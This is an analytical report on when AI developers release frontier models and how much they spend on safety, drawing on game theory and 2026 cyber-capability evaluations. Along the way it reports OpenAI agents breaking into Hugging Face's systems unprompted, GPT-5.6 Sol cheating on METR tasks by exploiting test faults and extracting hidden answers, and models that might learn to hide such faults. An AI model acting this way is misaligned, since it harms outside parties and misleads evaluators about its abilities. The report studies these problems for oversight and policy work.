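# Release timing and safety spending when a new AI capability may change the strategic situation

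## The decision, and the terms needed to analyse it

A company that trains large AI models must decide when to release each new model, who may use it, and how much money, computing power and staff time to put into making it safe. For most models these are ordinary business decisions. They are much harder when a new model may be able to do something dangerous that no earlier model could, because the company must act before anyone knows how far the new ability will change what attackers, defenders, rival firms and governments can do to one another. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose, has models for parts of this problem, and decision theory has rules for people who distrust their own models of a situation. Several developers faced this problem in public in 2026.

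On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model, after a few days of strong test results in coding and computer security. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a goal. Earlier OpenAI models had reached only the level below, "High". Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the company may not deploy a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, it must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

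OpenAI did not settle which level applied until 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so the company built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had yet reported. For 25 days, OpenAI had to decide what to do with the model when it could not yet judge how important it was.

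A developer in that position can release the model, hold it back, restrict who may use it, or move people and computing power to safety work. Developers did all of these in 2026. OpenAI released Astra in September with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview*. It held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised, the company's head of safety systems said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. In April, Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a group of companies for defensive work (Anthropic, 2026). SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic attributed the model's cyber skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning. A developer can therefore face this decision without having aimed for the dangerous skill. In November,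 Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved.

A developer can combine these options. For the release of Astra, OpenAI delayed the date, limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first, and spent more on safeguards. It is therefore easier to treat the decision as a choice of release date, audience and level of safety spending. Safety spending is the hardest of the three to observe from outside. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, and that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks. Neither figure includes alignment research (work on making models behave as intended) or the income lost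 to delay, so the total cost is unknown.

Competitors and regulators also make choices that affect the developer's decision. A competitor chooses its own release date, audience and safety spending, which changes what the developer gains by waiting. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Outsiders' estimates of a lead can be off by a large part of the lead. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Six reasons Claude Mythos is an inflection point* relayed a report that OpenAI was about six months behind Anthropic, but OpenAI's warning about Astra came four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, though it is debatable whether the two models are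 comparable. A regulator chooses what evidence and safeguards to demand and whether to block a release, and usually has to write its rules before the capability exists.

### Three kinds of not knowing

On 7 August OpenAI was uncertain about several things that need to be treated differently. The simplest kind of uncertainty is risk, where the outcome is unknown but the odds are known. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests. If real attackers send requests like those in the test and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts gets past the model's refusals is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%, before any other safeguard applies. The developer can weigh these odds against the cost of further protection.

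People often agree on the form of the description but disagree about a number in it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical model of a race to artificial general intelligence, assumes that safety rises with research time, with diminishing returns, at a speed set by a "safety learning rate" λ. It assumes only that λ is greater than zero. One curve of this shape is 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is research time in months and 1 is complete safety. Six weeks of research bring the developer 14% of the way to complete safety if λ is 0.1, and 53% of the way if λ is 0.5. (The curve and both values are illustrative.) Two executives could therefore accept the same formula and still disagree about whether a six-week delay is worthwhile. *Strategic Preemption* also describes actors who justify going faster because they believe they are better at safety than others, which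 amounts to each assuming a high λ for itself.

Economists call this kind of uncertainty ambiguity. A thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, described in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026), shows how it differs from risk. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences, because the first implies that black has a chance below one third and the second implies the same for yellow, yet the two chances must add up to two thirds. Formenti regards such choices as reasonable when the stakes are high. If he is right, a developer that cannot estimate λ need not pretend to have a single best guess.

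Researchers can test how much an unknown number matters by varying it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats a release as a game between a lab, a defender and an adversary. It takes its inputs from an "LLM-Delphi" panel, a variant of expert polling that uses language models. Because the panel's estimates differ, the paper draws 150 sets of values for each step from one model to the next and checks whether the best release strategy changes. This is a sensible test of the numbers, but it keeps the same players and possible moves throughout.

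Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about who the players are, what moves they can make and what their payoffs are. An ordinary description of AI misuse contains a developer, an attacker who asks the model for help, and a defender. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents working through a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no malicious user had asked them to. Better estimates of how often attackers succeed would not have fixed the description, because it left out agents that act without an attacker. OpenAI now lists unauthorised action by the model as a separate route to harm. Adding that move to the description made it possible to measure its frequency, and OpenAI built a test that places decoy targets around very hard tasks. The older model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of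 trials, and Astra did so in none.

The payoffs can be wrong as well. Security experts agreed that Mythos mattered, but some did not accept the most alarming claims about it, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. They disagreed about what the capability was worth to an attacker. The results in *Strategic Preemption* depend on the payoffs at the end of the race, so they would hold under a different account of how capability grows, including one with sudden leaps. They might not hold if a leap changed those payoffs.

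The formal literature divides uncertainty slightly differently. Formenti follows Lars Peter Hansen and Massimo Marinacci in distinguishing risk, ambiguity and misspecification. Under risk, the decision maker has one probability distribution. Under ambiguity, she has a set of them, written Q, and trusts that the correct one is in it. Under misspecification, she suspects that the correct one lies outside Q. Structural uncertainty overlaps with both ambiguity and misspecification, since a developer may be unsure which of two descriptions it has written down is right, or may fear that neither is. *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, 2023) presents an experiment that measures people's attitudes to each of the three separately.

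The third category is needed because a developer may not know every game it could be playing. If it had a complete list, it could give each game a probability and treat them all as one larger game in which chance first picks the one to be played. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) calls the assumption that the correct model is on the list "often questionable", and proposes a rule that also guards against models off the list, with less weight on the more distant ones. As Formenti explains, a decision maker expects more evidence to lead her to an entry on her list only if she trusts the list. OpenAI could learn from three more weeks of exploit tests whether Astra was above the Critical threshold, but not whether the threshold measured the right thing.

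Unawareness is the extreme case. A player who is unaware of an action has never thought of it, so she has made no judgement about how likely it is. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021) adds that she is also unaware of being unaware. OpenAI, by contrast, made a judgement about probabilities that could be corrected when it earlier concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered riskiest and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. A hospital whose security plan has no entry for an attack that no human ordered would have no such judgement to correct. Security teams are mostly in a milder position, because they know that their software contains undiscovered flaws but not what those flaws are. Game theorists can represent this with an imaginary action, such as "the attacker uses a flaw we have not found", but they cannot easily assign it a payoff. The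 2021 paper follows standard practice in taking payoffs as given, so it offers no theory of how bad an action is when nobody can describe it.

### Equilibrium in a two-firm game

Suppose two firms, A and B, have similar models and each must choose to be careful or fast without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below combine everything a firm cares about, with A's payoff first.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
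|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If firm B is careful, firm A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 2 by being fast. Being fast is therefore better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B because the table is symmetrical. In this prisoner's dilemma, both firms go fast and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful.

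The outcome in which both firms are fast is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing only its own choice. If both are careful, either firm can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by switching to speed, so that outcome is not an equilibrium. Better information about the rival would not make care the better choice. If A believes that B will be careful with probability p, A's expected payoff is 3p from care and 4p + 2(1 − p) from speed. Speed is better by 2 − p, which is at least 1 for any p.

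The payoffs are another matter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, grants that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but argues that recruits, and sometimes customers and the media, reward responsible firms strongly enough to counteract it. Suppose that these rewards cut the lone fast firm's payoff from 4 to 2.5. A firm facing a careful rival now does better to be careful, with 3 against 2.5, while a firm facing a fast rival still does better to be fast. Both outcomes are then equilibria, and care is the better choice for any firm that thinks its rival more than 80% likely to be careful. Amodei's evidence is largely his own experience of recruiting, which is not enough to say which table describes the industry. (A disaster cost that falls on both firms would change the table again.)

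Equilibrium also presupposes that the players know the game. Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, write that Nash equilibrium does not make sense without awareness, since a player who does not know what moves others have cannot consider what they will do. Their *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007) therefore has each player act on the game he believes he is in. Halpern and Rêgo note that even a slight chance that one player has never thought of defecting can be enough to produce cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times.

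A mixed strategy is a plan to choose at random with set probabilities. It has no use in the table above, where fast is always the better choice, but it matters when a predictable player is easy to exploit. For example, a regulator may be able to audit only some developers. If skipping a safety test saves a developer 1 and the penalty for being caught is 4, a developer that skips the test breaks even on average when the chance of an audit is one in four, and loses on average when the chance is higher. This works only if developers cannot predict whom the regulator will audit.

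In a first-mover game, or Stackelberg game, named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, one player chooses first and the other sees that choice before responding. Moving first does not help a firm in the original table, because the second firm goes fast whatever the first does. It does help when the lone fast firm's payoff is 2.5, because if the first firm chooses care, the second does best to follow, and both get 3. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported. Under the original table the delay gives Anthropic's rivals an advantage, whereas under the changed table it gives them a reason to slow down. A regulator can also move first. In the original table, a fine of more than 2 for going fast, if sure to be imposed, would make care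 the better choice for both firms.

Hazard is the chance of a catastrophe per unit of time, or per step of capability, given that none has happened yet. At a constant hazard of 1% a month, the chance of getting through a year is 0.99¹², about 89%. The choice of unit matters when weighing a delay. If the danger comes with each step of capability, waiting six weeks before taking the same step only postpones the danger, unless the developer uses the time for work that lowers the hazard. Amodei makes a related point when he argues that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and so rejects the comparison of AI development to a throw of dice with a fixed probability of disaster. On that view the hazard falls as safety spending rises, and how quickly it falls depends on numbers like λ that nobody has yet measured.

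## When a capability gain changes the strategic situation

A capability jump is a gain in what AI systems can do that is much larger, or comes much earlier, than the recent trend implied. A jump can leave the strategic situation roughly unchanged if attackers, defenders and rival firms can each adjust to it. Even a gain that follows the trend can change the situation if it removes the last defence against some attack. A developer judging how much a new model matters therefore has to assess the size of the gain and, separately, how the other players can respond.

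### How abrupt the gains have been

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 points, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen at a nearly constant 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Models without reasoning training gained only 6 points a year. In a newsletter, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. The date depends on how the lines are fitted, but both estimates show that the pace roughly doubled in 2024 and has been steady since.

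Between o1 in December 2024 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, no new record holder on the ECI beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points, which is less than the width of the 90% interval around a single recent score (five or six points). The index shows one break in the trend and no sudden gain after it. However, it has no score for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected companies, so it cannot show whether that model brought a sudden gain.

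It is also unclear which curve the data follow. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to each of four measures of progress and tested how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, two straight lines described the data best, with a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived and a slope two to three times steeper afterwards. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. These three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can train models by trial and error. The fourth measure, which allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though its data from before reasoning models covered only about a year.

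Cyber skills have improved less smoothly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures the length of self-contained hacking tasks by the time a human expert would need, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every 8 months, a 2.8-fold increase per year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, a 5.9-fold increase per year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends, and AISI could not say whether they were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

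The February trend did not depend on any one model's result, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. The task lengths are less certain, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

AISI also runs simulated attacks on small company networks, in which the model starts with a foothold and nobody defends the network. One of these "cyber ranges", "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Mythos Preview was the first AI system to complete it, and quotes AISI's remark that the best models of two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level tasks. A newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so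 in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. A regulator that tests a model once and relies on the result could miss a gain like the one between the two checkpoints, because the model's name did not change.

Part of this abruptness comes from scoring whole attacks. Suppose a model must get all 32 steps right, and each step succeeds independently with the same probability. A model that gets 90% of steps right then completes the attack only 3% of the time (0.9³²). At 96.3% per step it succeeds 30% of the time, which is GPT-5.5's rate, and at 98.4% it succeeds 60% of the time, which is the rate of the newer Mythos Preview. Real agents can retry a failed step, and ten attempts are a small sample, so these percentages are only illustrative. But an attacker usually cares about completing the attack, so a smooth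 gain in reliability can suddenly increase what an attacker can do, even while a general index such as the ECI barely moves.

### Three readings for one model

The newest models are close to the limit of what these tests can measure. AISI's longest hacking task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens (small chunks of text) per task. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a task length. These tests can therefore show that a model is above the trend, but not how far above.

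METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, had a worse problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task did not allow. METR detected this more often than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete half the time, depends almost entirely on how one counts the cheating attempts.

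| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the test |

METR does not regard any of these figures as robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that with a time horizon of 11.3 hours, Sol would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. The 270-hour figure is 24 times as long. AISI calculates from METR's earlier results that time horizons double about every 4.2 months, so the gap between the two figures equals about 19 months of progress.

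More trials would narrow the interval in each row of the table, but which row to use depends on what one wants to know. A customer who needs working software should count a cheated task as a failure. A hospital worried about break-ins has some reason to count it as a success, since intruders also find hidden information and exploit faults. The developer has to consider that the model itself may break rules without any attacker asking it to, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. These cases differ in who the players are and what they can do, so much of the spread from 11 to 270 hours is structural uncertainty rather than sampling error.

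Based on other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend, METR still believed that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. Sol's ECI score of 161.1 is consistent with this, as it is slightly below that of GPT-5.5 Pro from April. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats Sol as "High" in cyber and biological capability but below "High" in AI self-improvement. It would be odd to ignore so much agreement, but part of the argument is that the trend probably continued, and that would be false if capabilities had jumped.

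The cheating itself is hard to interpret. METR found it mildly reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI noticed, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A later model with far fewer detected faults could be more worrying, in METR's view, since it might have learned to hide them. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.)

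### When AI speeds up AI research

Past trends would also be a poor guide if AI began to speed up its own development. AI systems help researchers find better algorithms, better algorithms make the next systems more capable, and those systems help researchers more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines when this loop produces self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human staff or computing power.

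Their answer uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities around it. Suppose that 1% more capability raises the rate of algorithmic discovery by 0.5%, and that 1% better algorithms raise capability by 0.8%. A 1% improvement in algorithms then comes back as 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4% faster discovery. Existing algorithms can also affect discovery directly, by making the next improvement easier or harder to find. If that direct effect is 0.3%, the total is 0.7%. (All these values are illustrative.)

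The growth rate rises only if a 1% increase in the stock of algorithms speeds up discovery by more than 1%. If discovery speeds up by only 0.7%, growth slows. Because the elasticities multiply, a single low one weakens the whole loop. For example, an AI system that writes excellent code adds little to the pace of research if its developer has no spare chips to run experiments.

To compare this condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as a product of three terms:

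return to research effort × extra research effort from more capable AI × extra capability from better algorithms > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They put the last term at about 6.5, measuring capability by the ECI. The middle term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each additional ECI point would have to increase research effort by more than about 15%.

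The actual figure seems to be lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, AI had no clearly established benefit for engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic engineers later reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4), which makes the product of the three terms about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

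They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But the 9% gain per point is an average over more than a year, and they expect the gain to be rising. If productivity grew by half over the first eight points, then rose to four times its starting level over the last eight, the recent gain would be 13% a point, close to the threshold. The estimate therefore describes the recent past only roughly and gives a developer little assurance about the next model.

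The loop could also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training consists of two processes that initially use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computing needs to zero, the total would fall only by half. The developer would see a real acceleration while the total was falling, but could not tell from the rate alone how soon it would end. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a narrow acceleration, confined to tasks such as algorithm design and mathematics in which computers can check the results. That could still matter a great deal for computer security, where an attack either works or does not, even if most of the economy changed little.

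In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) distinguishes AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do, from its efficiency, the amount of research it produces on those tasks per unit of computing power. If AI becomes more efficient but cannot take on new tasks, the tasks left to humans limit how fast research can proceed. If AI can do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, a fixed stock of chips has to be spread across all of them, and the supply of automated research does not grow. With fixed staff and chips, research can therefore keep accelerating only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough.

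In Tadepalli's model, efficiency and capability each have a rate of return, which must exceed 1. The return for efficiency is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research inputs, 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The return for capability is 3.45, which measures how fast automation raises the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research. The 95% intervals are wide, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. In 200,000 random draws from plausible inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases.

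Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, since the input ranges reflect published estimates that are noisy and sometimes cover different periods. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of draws, which is a more robust result. Knowing efficiency's growth rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizons and assumes that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work. This estimate becomes hard to update if METR cannot measure the newest models.

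Cunningham and colleagues find the loop too weak, while Tadepalli puts it near the threshold. The results differ because Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strongly recent capability gains have raised research effort, whereas Tadepalli asks what would eventually happen if past rates of improvement continued. A loop that is too weak today could still become self-sustaining later. Tadepalli's model also omits the computing power needed for experiments, potentially one of the main bottlenecks, so its near-even result could be too high. If the loop did become self-sustaining, Cunningham and colleagues expect that small technical gaps between developers could become large gaps in power.

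### What a stronger move is worth

Even a much stronger capability may give its holder only a small advantage if opponents can adapt. *Rock, Paper, Scissors, ... Dynamite* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a children's game. One player, the holder, gets an extra move called Dynamite, which beats Rock and Paper but loses to Scissors. The holder no longer needs Paper, because Dynamite does at least as well against every move the rival can play. The table shows the holder's payoff, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The rival's payoff is the opposite.

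| Holder plays | Rival plays Scissors | Rival plays Rock | Rival plays Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scissors | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Rock | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Dynamite | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Both players need a mixed strategy here. Let the holder play Scissors, Rock and Dynamite with probabilities s, r and d. In equilibrium the rival's three moves must all do equally well against this mixture, so the holder's average payoff v is the same in every column:

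r − d = v, d − s = v, s − r + d = v

Adding the three equations gives d = 3v, so r = 4v and s = 2v. Since the probabilities add up to 1, v = 1/9. Applying the same method to the rows gives the rival's mixture.

| | Scissors | Rock | Paper | Dynamite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either player in the ordinary game | 3/9 | 3/9 | 3/9 | n/a |
| Holder | 2/9 | 4/9 | 0 | 3/9 |
| Rival | 4/9 | 2/9 | 3/9 | n/a |

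On average, the holder wins one more round than it loses in every nine. If a draw counts as half a win, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 55.6%, which is not much for a move that beats two of the rival's three options. The holder plays Dynamite only a third of the time, as often as it would have played Paper without Dynamite. The main change is in the rival's behaviour. The rival plays Scissors more often to guard against Dynamite, and the holder exploits this by playing more Rock. Rock contributes four ninths of the holder's advantage and Dynamite three ninths. Counting how often a company or an attacker uses a new AI capability may therefore be a poor way to judge what the capability is worth.

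The advantage also disappears if the rival gets the same move. Paper is then useless to both players, and Rock, Scissors and Dynamite form a game with the same structure as the original, in which each player has a 50% chance of winning. In larger games, a new move is usually worth less. Lohn gives an example with seven moves on each side, in which Dynamite beats three of the rival's moves, loses to one and draws with the rest. The player with Dynamite has only a 51.4% chance of winning. If the rival then gets a weaker Dynamite that beats only two moves, but the right two, the rival becomes the favourite. A firm with the more capable model can therefore be in a worse position than a competitor whose weaker model happens to counter the moves the firm depends on.

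If Dynamite also beats Scissors, it has no counter. When only one player has it, that player uses it every round and always wins. When both have it, every round is a draw, and their average payoffs are the same as in the ordinary game. Changing a single entry in Lohn's table so that Dynamite draws with Scissors raises the holder's average payoff from 1/9 to 1/3 and its chance of winning to 66.7%. Removing the rival's last good reply is therefore worth far more than the size of the change in the table suggests. AISI's cyber ranges have no active defences, so they measure how strong an attack is when the opponent does not reply, but give much less information about whether a good reply exists.

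Lohn's game leaves out several things that matter for a release decision. The most serious omission is the possibility that both players lose at once. Suppose that both players lose an average of 0.2 each time Dynamite is used, as they would with a 1% chance of an accident in which each loses 20. The holder still plays Dynamite a third of the time, because its mixture has to keep the rival indifferent between moves and the accident hurts the rival equally whichever move it picks. The holder's average payoff falls from 0.11 to 0.04, so it is still better off than without Dynamite, while the rival's falls from −0.11 to −0.18. Together they lose 0.13 a round, whereas in the ordinary game they would break even. The holder does better to give up Dynamite altogether only when its own average loss from each use exceeds 1/3.

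Lohn also assumes that both players know all the moves and have already adjusted to them. A rival that has never thought of Dynamite would keep playing Scissors, Rock and Paper a third of the time each. The holder could then play Dynamite every round and win two rounds in three, tripling its equilibrium advantage. A rival that knows about Dynamite but needs months to change its play is just as exposed until it does. A hospital may be in this position if it learns of a new kind of attack before it can repair its systems. The game also leaves out moves that neither player has thought of.

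## When to release: timing against competitors

A developer that waits before releasing a model can use the time to make it safer and to learn more about what it can do. Waiting also has option value, which is the benefit of keeping an irreversible choice open until the developer knows more. A competitor can destroy that value by releasing first, so a developer may release earlier than it would like, a response economists call preemption.

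### One developer alone

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) starts with a single developer and two periods. The developer can release its model in the first period, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to release it. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe model earns 100 in each period it is on sale, an unsafe one costs the developer 300 in liability, and the model has a 30% chance of being unsafe. If the developer can withdraw an unsafe model after one period, immediate release earns 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 300 = 50 on average.

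A developer that waits gives up the first period's income but avoids some bad releases. If its test catches 90% of unsafe models and never rejects a safe one, it earns 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 0.1 × 300 = 61 by waiting, compared with 50 by releasing at once. If the test catches only half of the unsafe models, it earns 25 by waiting and does better to release at once and observe the result.

This is an uncomfortable result, because the newest models are close to the limit of what AISI and METR can measure, and the calculation turns poor tests into a reason for early release. It depends on the developer being able to take the model back. If the harm continues into the second period, perhaps because thieves have copied the model, immediate release loses 40 on average and waiting is better with either test. Choi and colleagues cite a similar finding by Joshua Gans, that the case for delay depends on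 how people learn about harms and on whether they can reverse them. (Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, whom they also cite, favour gradual adoption when society can learn about the risks over time.)

Suppose the developer has a competitor and would secure the whole market by releasing first, but would lose a fifth of it on average by waiting. With the better test, waiting now earns 0.8 × 61 = 49, slightly less than immediate release, although the AI model is no safer than before. Competition does not always encourage early release. In a 2002 economic model by Helen Weeds, rivals who face enough uncertainty all delay.

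### The "suicide region"

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that this restraint disappears when a catastrophe would hurt the developer that waited as much as the one that deployed. Two developers are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the race ends when either deploys it. If the AGI is safe, it is worth V in total, of which the follower gets a share S. If it is unsafe, each developer loses D. Deployment costs the leader I. The chance that the AGI is safe, π, rises with research time τ along the curve introduced earlier, 1 − e^(−λτ). The expected payoffs are:

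leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A developer faces the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, whether it leads or follows, so this term cancels when it compares the two. Leading is therefore better whenever V exceeds the preemption threshold, I / ((1 − 2S)π), which does not depend on D. However, deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π), which *Strategic Preemption* calls the survival threshold. If V lies between the two thresholds, in the "suicide region", each developer would rather deploy than let the other do so, although the leader expects a net loss.

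If λ is 0.5 a year, the chance of safety is 39% after one year of research and 78% after three. The table shows the thresholds for a winner-takes-all race (S = 0) with D = 100 and I = 10. The last column is the value at which deployment would benefit the two developers taken together.

| Research time | Chance of safety | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Joint threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
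| 1 year | 39% | 25 | 180 | 334 |
| 3 years | 78% | 13 | 42 | 70 |

Suppose V is 100. If the leader releases after one year, it expects to lose 31 and the follower expects to lose 61, so each developer prefers to lead. If the leader released after three years, it would expect to gain 45. *Strategic Preemption* treats the joint threshold as the social optimum but counts only the two developers' losses. A catastrophe that also harmed everyone else would justify a longer wait.

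A larger D, meaning a worse possible catastrophe, raises the survival threshold but leaves the preemption threshold unchanged, so the suicide region grows. This differs from a nuclear standoff, where a country that does not strike first can expect peace to continue, so a more destructive war makes striking less attractive. A developer in the AGI model cannot expect to avoid catastrophe by waiting.

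But if neither developer ever deployed, both would get zero, which is much better than losing 31. The usual explanation for why they deploy anyway works backwards from a later date. With V fixed at 100, each developer would rather lead than follow after three years, so each would want to deploy just before the other. Expecting this, each would want to deploy a little earlier still, and so on back to the date when leading is no better than following. In this example that date comes after only two and a half months, when the chance of safety is 10% and each developer expects to lose 90.

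The argument holds only if each developer believes that the other would deploy a moment later. Suppose instead that the rival needed another year and would spend it on safety research. The chance of catastrophe would then be 37% if the first developer waited and 61% if it deployed now, so D would no longer cancel. With V at 100, deploying now would still be slightly better if D were 100, but waiting would be better if D were above 123. The claim that the size of the catastrophe cannot deter anyone is therefore much too strong when the competitor is months away from deployment.

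*Strategic Preemption* accepts part of this point. If reliable monitoring shows that a rival cannot deploy for a long time, the leader can go back to weighing benefits against risks. But monitoring could start a sprint, since a developer that learns its rival is almost ready may deploy an unsafe system first.

D matters again when developers believe that one AGI is safer than another. If a developer believes after one year that its own AGI has a 39% chance of being safe and its rival's only 29%, deploying first reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 10. That offsets the whole cost of deployment, so its preemption threshold falls from 25 to zero. A larger D would make this developer more eager to deploy. A "warning shot", a limited disaster that convinces developers that the danger is greater than they thought, could therefore speed up the race.

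*Strategic Preemption* proposes changing the payoffs, either by having the leader post collateral that it forfeits if it deploys without independent safety certification, or by having the leader share the prize with the follower. With the numbers in the table, collateral of 200 or a follower's share of 46% would raise the preemption threshold after one year to 334. No developer could post enough collateral to cover a global catastrophe, as the paper concedes, but smaller sums would also raise the threshold.

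### Whether a capability jump changes the result

*Strategic Preemption* is right that a sudden jump in V would not move its two thresholds, but a jump can change the outcome of the race. With one year of safety research, smooth growth ends the race when V reaches 25, at the bottom of the suicide region, where the leader expects to lose 61. A jump from 20 to 100 also leaves V in the region, but the leader expects to lose only 31. A jump from 20 to 200 takes V above the region, and the leader expects to gain 8. How capability grows therefore affects both how often developers deploy at an expected loss and how large that loss is.

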